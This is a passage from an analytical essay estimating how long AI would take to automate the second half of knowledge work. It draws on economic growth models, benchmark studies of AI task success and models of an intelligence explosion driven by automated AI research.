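| 0.8 | 14.5 years | 49 years |

When η = 0.5, the curve is 1 / (1 + t/τ), and each halving of the human share takes twice as long as the one before. When η = 0.2, each halving takes 16 times as long as the one before. As η approaches one, the curve approaches exponential decay, in which AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

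Farboodi and colleagues use η = 0.2 in their illustrations, without estimating it. In their plotted example, automation climbs steeply, then slows when machines do about 95% of tasks. The time axis has no calendar units, and the climb looks steep only because the axis is long enough to show the slow final phase. When they magnify the beginning 100,000 times, it is almost a straight line. An economist in that early period could easily extend the line and predict full automation too early.

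The 2,800-year figure assumes a fixed stock of capital, so it isn't a forecast. Farboodi and colleagues justify the assumption as an approximation to a shorter run in which supply chains limit computing power. By the reasoning above, the human share shrinks when capital becomes more plentiful as well as when it becomes more productive. If the stock of machines grew by 10% a year, that alone would cut the human share by about 9% of what remains each year, rather than by an ever smaller percentage. In a version of the model where households save and invest and all tasks benefit equally from data, machines do everything within a finite time. Output also becomes infinite at that moment, so this version leaves out whatever would limit growth in practice.

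η is also hard to estimate. Researchers have measured how language models' errors fall as training data grows, but estimating η also requires knowing how those errors affect economic productivity. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the inverse of the error, perhaps raised to some power, which they call a substantial assumption. A lawyer whose contracts contain half as many mistakes as another's may be worth slightly more or ten times as much, depending on what the mistakes cost.

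They also find that if tasks substitute for one another very easily (σ above 1/η, or 5 in their example) and differ enough in how well they use data, firms concentrate capital on the tasks machines do best and never automate the rest. This seems unlikely to prevent full automation across the whole economy, because most estimates of σ are far lower. The obstacle also disappears when data from each task helps with others, directly or through a chain of similar tasks. In their simulations, these spillovers raise the level of automation but don't change its slow long-run pace.

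Spillovers can also be uneven. Suppose experience with some software tasks helps machines a great deal with other software tasks but little with other work. Software might then become so productive that firms put all their capital there and take longer to automate anything else. In the paper's formula, this delay arises only if tasks are substitutes. If they are complements, cheap software makes the other tasks more valuable and draws capital towards them. Automation could still pause around the halfway point because machines have too little data on the remaining tasks, but firms would have a growing incentive to collect it.

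### Whether there is a hardest task

Data is only one measure of difficulty. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Their tasks are much smaller than those in O\*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves. The speed of automation then depends on how many tasks lie at each level.

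In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit. It follows a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed pattern often used to describe large fortunes. Each time the maximum complexity machines can handle rises by a given factor, they take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, which produces economic growth of about 2% a year, close to that of advanced countries over the past century. Machines do 60.8% of tasks at the start, so they would reach 90% after 137 years and 99% after 367.

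This starting point is above one half because it counts everything machines have taken over since the Industrial Revolution, so it is not comparable with half of today's knowledge work. The 1% pace is also an expectation based on the past, and there is no particular reason AI should keep to it.

In the other main scenarios, there is a hardest task, and machines reach it on a definite date. Korinek and Suh argue that human brains have finite computing capacity, so the tasks people can do must have finite complexity too. The date is 20 years after the start in one scenario and five years in the other, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for AI that matches people in general. These durations are assumptions, so the scenarios are not evidence of how long automation takes, but they do show how much depends on the most complex tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the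 Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between them.

Human tasks almost certainly have some upper limit of difficulty, but this guarantees only that automation ends eventually, which could be far away. Korinek and Suh also choose a distribution of tasks in which the automated share rises in a straight line. If there are fewer tasks near the top, the end comes later. For instance, if the remaining share falls with the square of the time left, an economy that took four years to get from 10% to 50% would need another 6.5 years to reach 90%, 10 years to reach 99% and just under 12 years to finish. Some tasks might also never be automated for reasons other than difficulty. For example, people may not want a machine as their priest or judge, however capable it is.

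The shape of the tail also determines what happens to wages. In the model, automation makes workers more productive but crowds them into fewer tasks, while investment gives them more machines to work with. With an unlimited tail and the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep rising in the long run as long as people lose less than about 18% of their remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages fall to what an equivalent machine earns. At the 14% a year in the four-year example, wages would still grow by 6% to 7% a year. These figures depend on capital being able to grow by 18% a year, far faster than in any real economy, so wages would probably start falling at a much slower pace of automation.

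If there is a hardest task, wages collapse before machines can do it. In the five-year scenario this happens after about three years, when so few human tasks remain that labour is no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixture in which AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but takes much longer to automate the long tail that remains. Wages collapse at first, but start growing again around year nine because investment has caught up. This mixture is probably the most relevant case for a world where AI has just easily automated half of knowledge work. A slow second half would be good for workers in the long run, but not for those who lose their jobs in the first few years.

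### How AI improves on ordinary work

Neither of these models measures how long the last tasks take to automate. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the most extensive evidence on how AI improves across ordinary work. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets gradually better at almost everything.

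Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select the O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks as they might come up on an ordinary workday, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. After discarding and replacing about 43% of the data to ensure quality, the team had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

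Workers considered 60% of the answers usable as they were, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long. Newer models outperformed older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks, while larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks.

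Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, although the study covered only the tasks in those trades that AI could answer in text. In about half the occupational groups, success rates were significantly lower for longer tasks. They fell most steeply in personal care and service, by 9.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length.

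The best models' success rate on text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed on 88% to 97% of text-based tasks by 2030, depending on task length, or 85% to 96% if the work has to match an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound, since computing power may not keep growing as quickly.

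These projections follow a logistic curve. At the measured pace, a success rate of 50% would take about six years to reach 90% and twelve to reach 99%, somewhat slower than in the opening example. But the team chose the curve before extrapolating, and most of the observed success rates lie between 44% and 67%, where a logistic curve is almost straight. The data therefore can't show how progress slows near 100%. A different S-shaped curve gave similar projections, but this is only mildly reassuring because the data can't test that curve near 100% either.

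A firm may also be unable to hand over any task completely to AI that does acceptable work 60% of the time on every task, because a person still has to find the other 40%. Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. In early 2024, the best models succeeded on 67% of six-minute tasks and 44% of five-day tasks. At the measured rate of improvement, five-day tasks reach any given success rate only about two and a half years after six-minute ones, and the gap between legal work and repair work is about two years. If employers required 95% reliability, AI might therefore meet the standard for few tasks for a long time, and then for most of them within a few years. In that case, it would take a long time to automate the first half of the work, but not long to automate the rest.

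That conclusion applies only to the tasks in the study, which exclude much of the work that could take longest to automate. Each example gave the AI all the information it needed. The AI didn't have to search through files, operate software or ask a client questions, which is most of the work in many jobs. If a consultant spends four days finding out what is wrong with a company and one day writing the report, an example that states the problem tests only the writing.

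This could also explain part of the flat relation between length and success. A week-long job became a description of about 150 words and an answer of at most 700, so the AI system did not have to carry out a week's worth of steps. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, if it mattered, should have hurt AI on longer tasks, and most answers were well below it. They also calculate that errors in workers' estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to produce such a flat relation. Neither point fully answers the objection, because workers can estimate the real job's length correctly even if the written example leaves out most of its difficulty.

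### Long and messy work

AI's success rate falls much more steeply with task length in tests that require it to carry out a task step by step. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, mainly uses software and research tasks with fairly clear goals. It summarises the results as a time horizon. An AI system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 the horizon was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

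Few employers would accept work that fails half of the time. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's data, the success rate fell about four times as steeply with task length as in their own study. On that curve, the tasks an AI system completes 80% of the time are about one nineteenth as long as those it completes 50% of the time. A system that succeeds half of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes. The gap for any one system is probably smaller, because combining systems of different ability tends to flatten the curve.

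Even so, this gap may close quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 50 minutes to 16 hours in about a year and a half, and to a working month of 160 hours about 14 months later. If the trend lasts and the tasks resemble those in the tests, task length alone seems unlikely to delay automation of the second half for decades.

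Many tasks don't resemble the ones in METR's main tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to use a computer by looking at the screen, so a system with a five-hour horizon on METR's main tests might manage only about three minutes on these tasks. Horizons for both kinds of task have grown at about the same rate. A hundredfold difference is between six and seven doublings, so at the recent pace computer use is two to three years behind. This is consistent with AI merely lagging at computer use, and gives no sign that AI can't learn it.

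The GDPval benchmark comes closer to paid work. OpenAI built it with hundreds of experts, who based its tasks on their own occupations. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the economic effects of AI were modest. Part of the reason is surely that firms take time to adopt anything new. But Epoch AI also argues that most jobs are not clean and self-contained in the way tests have to be for researchers to run them often.

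One of its researchers gave AI systems three tasks from his own job to see what such tests miss. The results and forecasts follow.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE model's interactive website | A working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
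| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | Mid-2028 |

Three tasks from one person's job are a very small sample, and the researcher spent less than an hour on each. AI systems have also improved since then, so the predicted dates may be too late. His explanation of why his job would outlast those tasks is more useful. Once AI can prepare good questions for a podcast, the difficult part is asking a good follow-up question during the conversation. People often discover such obstacles only after AI has removed the earlier ones. He expects AI to do large parts of his job between 2027 and 2029 and all of it a handful of years later.

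Most counts of "remaining" tasks are too low because lists of an occupation's tasks leave out things people do without thinking, such as realising that a client has asked for the wrong thing. If AI automates half of the listed work first, these unlisted tasks will make the second half take longer than it appears. They will probably add years, and could add decades if AI has to master them one by one.

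### One system that can learn any job

The same graduate can become an accountant, a journalist or a diplomat, mainly by spending a few years learning the job. If developers built an AI system that learned as well as that graduate, it would need little data on each remaining task, so the rarest knowledge jobs would no longer be the last to be automated. The system could learn by reading manuals, watching colleagues and having its mistakes corrected. Developers could then copy what it had learned to thousands of other systems, which no employer can do with an experienced worker.

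On this view, the curves above describe AI systems that cannot learn in this way. Such systems might take many years to automate half of knowledge work, and a better learner would then automate almost everything else at once, even if the remaining tasks became no easier and produced no more data. In the data model, the new system would have a much higher η. Going from 50% to 90% takes thousands of years when η is 0.2, but about 15 years when it is 0.8. In Korinek and Suh's model, a better algorithm would lower the computing power that every task requires, so machines could suddenly do many more of the tasks in the tail.

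The human brain shows that such a learner is possible. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) lists what would be enough to match it on any cognitive task. The brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 by the age of 30, and learns from what one person experiences in that time. The instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, so the learning algorithm must be smaller than 100 megabytes. On most tasks, developers already have enough computing power and data but lack the algorithm.

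Erdil also shows how badly people have predicted the order in which AI would learn tasks. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could write out the rules, but language models later learned many tasks for which nobody can write rules. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025. Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years. The estimate counts savings only on tasks that AI was already close to doing.

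Erdil agrees that past progress is often the better guide for tasks AI already does with some competence. The trends Mertens and colleagues found can therefore be right for the work they tested without showing when AI will first be able to run a negotiation. Every curve in this section has this weakness, because a score of zero on a task today doesn't show whether AI will be able to do it in one year or in thirty.

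But we can't tell from the brain how soon anyone will find the algorithm. Erdil makes a deliberately cautious estimate based on how much computing power the search might take. Developers had already used up to 10^30 operations, and evolution can't have used more than about 10^45. If the answer is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between those two, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true figure should be considerably higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

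The same method allows for a long wait before a sudden finish. Without Erdil's adjustments, an even chance requires an increase of 7.5 orders of magnitude, which would take until about 2037 at a thousandfold every five years. If AI could do half of knowledge work in 2028, the rest might be automated within a single year, but only after a decade of slow progress.

There is some evidence that AI is becoming a general learner. Developers train one model for all uses, and it can answer questions about both computer security and business ethics. Newer models have also improved by similar amounts across most occupations, which fits this explanation better than the idea that automating each job requires its own data. But answering questions about a job is only part of doing it, and developers trained these models on an enormous amount of text covering most occupations, so these results don't show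 that AI can learn a job from little data. Studies that Farboodi and colleagues cite find that training on one task reliably helps with similar tasks but has mixed benefits for different kinds of task.

Even an AI system that learns very well would need information to learn from. Much of what an experienced employee knows is in conversations and habits that nobody records, and a firm may refuse to share them. Some lessons also take time, such as whether a ten-year investment was wise, and running a thousand copies of an AI system would not shorten the wait. People face the same limits, however, and still become competent within a few years. The limits are therefore a reason to expect that automating the last knowledge jobs will take years after a general learner appears, but not many decades. Physical skills also need a body that can perform them, which better learning does not provide.

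The article-writing test is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI already learns like a new employee. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. It added the missing graphs and links but made new mistakes, and the text remained stiff and inaccurate. A good new colleague would have improved more and remembered the advice for the next article. Newer systems may do better. If one became reliable at an unfamiliar job after a few weeks of such comments, there would be much less reason to expect the last tasks in knowledge work to take a long time to automate.

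## What happens when AI does AI research

Developing better learning algorithms is itself knowledge work, and AI companies may automate most of that work before half of all knowledge work is automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI researchers work mainly on computers and can often measure whether a change has helped. Their employers know this work better than any other and have detailed records of it. They could also gain a lead over competitors by automating it, and they don't have to persuade any customers first.

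If AI takes over research early, the second half of knowledge work could follow much faster than the first. Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration so strong that years of progress take months or less. This depends mainly on whether the AI systems doing research grow in number and ability faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### The loop as a formula

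Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing power a given ability requires. Economists often assume that A grows at the rate

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where R is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

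While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If we write r for λ/β, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by

2^(λ−β) = 2^(λ(1−1/r)).

Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. The table shows how long eight doublings take if the first takes six months and the number of chips stays the same. Eight doublings make algorithms 256 times as efficient. Davidson's 2023 estimates imply that going from automating half of cognitive tasks to automating all of them takes a similar increase in effective compute, 300-fold, if tasks are evenly spaced.

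| λ | r | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Second doubling takes | Eight doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.2 months | 1.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 128 years |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how strongly. The 128 years in the last row show only that AI researchers could not keep up the pace by improving software alone. They are not a forecast, because companies would keep buying chips.

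In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after 20.5 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a result as a sign that the formula stops describing reality before that date. Algorithms can't become more efficient without limit, so r must eventually fall below one. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. (Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β. His r is above one whenever the r used here is, but in the first row it equals 1.5 instead of 2.)

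### What r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research input has grown. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above one.

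Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software progress, and find that within about a year and a half AI would improve ten times faster than it does now.

With the same values, eight doublings take about 17 months, compared with 36 months at a constant pace. How much of that time is saved during the automation of the second half of knowledge work depends on when AI takes over the research.

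| When AI takes over all AI research | Time from half to all of knowledge work automatable |
|---|---|
| One year before the halfway point | 6 months |
| At the halfway point | 17 months |
| Two years after the halfway point | 34 months |
| Never | 36 months |

These durations are simple arithmetic on the published values, assuming evenly spaced tasks and a fixed number of chips. If the first doubling took eight months instead of 4.5, the four durations would be about 19, 30, 49 and 64 months. But if developers automate their own work only near the end, the loop has hardly any time to shorten the second half.

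The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep the speedup below double, and Ord describes λ as at most one. If λ is 0.5 and r stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes 3.7 years and eight doublings take 26 months. The time for eight doublings changes less because the first few happen at close to the original pace with either value of λ.

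Estimates of r could be wrong in either direction for other reasons. Developers were using far more computing power every year while algorithms improved, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use software tools, and including them could raise r. The estimates also concern how efficiently models can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a finished model.

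*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gets a lower figure by counting computing power as well as people among the research inputs. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, and the paper assumes that inputs also tripled, which gives a return (r) of one. At that value, progress is on the border between speeding up and slowing down. The result depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates for recent progress range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, those estimates put r between 0.8 and 2.1.

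Progress outside software can also help sustain the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The model breaks down at that point, and AI could become able to do all knowledge work well before then.

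Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone can sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. Tom Davidson is an author of that paper, the multi-sector model and Chan and colleagues' article, so these assessments are not independent.

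### A sudden increase in researchers

The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI replaces a few thousand human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI workforce might be from how much text AI systems can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from two million to 200 million.

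This assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than current ones. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to use all of that computing power for research. But even a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and nothing else limits research. If the pace only quadrupled, eight doublings would take about four months instead of 17. Such a jump could shorten the second half more than the gradual acceleration that follows, so much depends on how much a huge number of AI researchers can achieve.

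### What could slow the loop down

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Epoch AI has estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs for released models, and the rest went into experiments and other training. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

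How much this matters depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit, because they improve the experiments and the large runs by the same factor. But developers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI may find better ways to do this. Some improvements to algorithms also need no experiments.

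New algorithms may depend on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. Once AI researchers had found all the algorithms that the existing chips could use, progress would stop until more chips arrived. Some evidence suggests that past improvements worked best at large scale. But developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms like that. With a fixed supply of chips, they might find algorithms that don't need more compute.

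People may also remain better than AI at some parts of research, such as judging which idea is worth a large experiment. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce growth spurts, in which progress is rapid until the part that AI can't improve limits further progress.

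Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes a start by dividing the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating how far AI automates each on a scale from zero to five. Some tasks may disappear. For example, a human researcher has to write a memo about the results, but AI systems might share what they know in some other way.

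The formula assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible even if AI can do every task. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology", and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

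If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the loop follows the formula. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the algorithms, an explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. So an r above one alone doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell thinks switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make teams of AI systems more varied,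 and notes that these systems could improve their judgement much faster than people do.

The limit probably matters less for automating the second half of knowledge work than for a long explosion, since a large one-time gain might provide much of a 300-fold increase. Trammell proposes testing the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring when additional agents stop helping.

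Training runs can take three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until it has been trained. Ord calls the time to go around the loop once the *generation time*. If each generation takes six months and makes algorithms ten times as efficient, a 300-fold increase takes three generations, or a year and a half, regardless of how many researchers there are. Later generations could bring larger gains, so growth could still be extremely fast. But, like the delays in Davidson's model, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero for the curve to become vertical. Ord also shows that progress can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, which the usual formula doesn't allow for.

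Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient algorithms also shorten the training needed for a given ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. With both, developers still have to run slow experiments when the results determine what to try next.

### What the companies reported in 2026

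AI companies have published more about their own automation in 2026 than before, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Epoch AI's scale uses the same word for its fourth level, where AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to produce its ratings, so they are not independent.

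If AI handles 26% of tasks, the rule from Davidson's model implies that output rises by a factor of at least 1.35 and, even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, at most 2.5. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives people with the tasks they still lead.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted such a system for late 2026 and fully automated research for 2028. By its own measurements, then, the company met the first date. But according to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues,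 who include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, note that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to calculate whether AI improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is one, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for the feedback loop to sustain itself, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

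The actual effect appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research also depends on computing power. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

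That is reasonable evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over those 16 points, but weaker evidence about the most recent models. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the gain may be larger for the latest points than for the earlier ones. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported gains would exceed.

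The same model also gives the share of research budgets that companies would have to spend on running AI for the loop to sustain itself. Existing estimates suggest that one more point of ability is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending, and at 15%, all of it. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the starting share, so outsiders can't tell whether AI now takes up a large or small part of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these spending shares, which would take little effort and would be more informative than another productivity survey.

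### What faster AI research does not speed up

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other knowledge work. When an AI system changes a training program, it can run the program and see whether the change helped. A negotiator may have to wait months to learn whether a deal was good, and even then something other than the negotiation may have caused the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in "narrow" abilities, such as programming, mathematics and games, than in "broad" ones.

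In that case, the loop would finish automating the easily measured part of knowledge work and leave much of the rest. The 300-fold calculations above assume that every doubling of efficiency brings AI equally closer to doing all tasks, which would no longer hold. But if AI researchers discovered an algorithm that learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples, progress in narrow tasks would quickly spread to the others. This is the main way automated research could shorten the time needed to automate the many tasks with little data.

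A trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years, however quickly AI designed the treatment. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that AI can help design vaccines quickly, but people still have to manufacture them, distribute them and give them to each patient. Better AI can help researchers choose which treatments to test and may replace some trials with simulations, but someone has to check that the simulations are accurate.

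Construction and legal processes also take time. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *Economist* figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI progress still depends on more chips, such delays slow AI research. Governments might also slow the research deliberately. Chan and colleagues recommend that they consider limits on how much AI abilities may increase within a given period, and Ord mentions compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

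Customers and employees change their habits slowly too. Suppose that automating the remaining half of knowledge work takes two years of AI research, followed by three years in which firms reorganise, regulators approve new uses and clients learn to trust them. Making the research ten times as fast would shorten the total from five years to 3.2, and making it a hundred times as fast would cut only about two more months.

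Automating physical work depends even less on software research alone. In a review of how AI could affect economic growth, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the economy's transformation but might not cause it on its own. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines.

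## How the remaining human tasks limit output and raise the reward for automating them

Even if AI did half of all knowledge work for free, the economy would still depend on people for the other half and for most physical work. A builder with free drawings and permit applications can't finish more houses than the bricklayers can build. Economists call tasks like bricklaying in this example bottlenecks or weak links. They slow the automation of the remaining work by limiting output, which leaves less money to invest in AI, chips and robots. But they also speed it up, because they become expensive, which increases the reward for automating them.

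Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI developers to these bottlenecks. Part of that disagreement is about how much automation raises output rather than how fast automation happens.

### Output from complementary tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over more and more tasks. Bottlenecks may hold back growth in their model, though it can still explode if AI takes over all production of goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let both people and machines get better at each task over time. Firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Output is

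Y = (Σ α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y_i is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do, α_i is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = Σ α_i / Y_i. Each task adds a term to the sum, and the term shrinks as people or machines do more of the task. In a competitive market, a task's share of the sum equals its share *s* of total spending. If AI does the task in unlimited quantity at no cost, its term drops to zero and the sum falls to 1 − *s* times its old value. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*). The same steps for any σ below one give

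(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. For knowledge work, Jones and Tonetti use a rough share of one third of GDP, which is half of all labour income. The table applies the formula to half of knowledge work and to all of it.

| σ | Output with half of knowledge work free | Output with all of it free | Gain from the second half alone |
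|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 times | 1.19 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.50 times | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1.73 times | 3.38 times | 95% |

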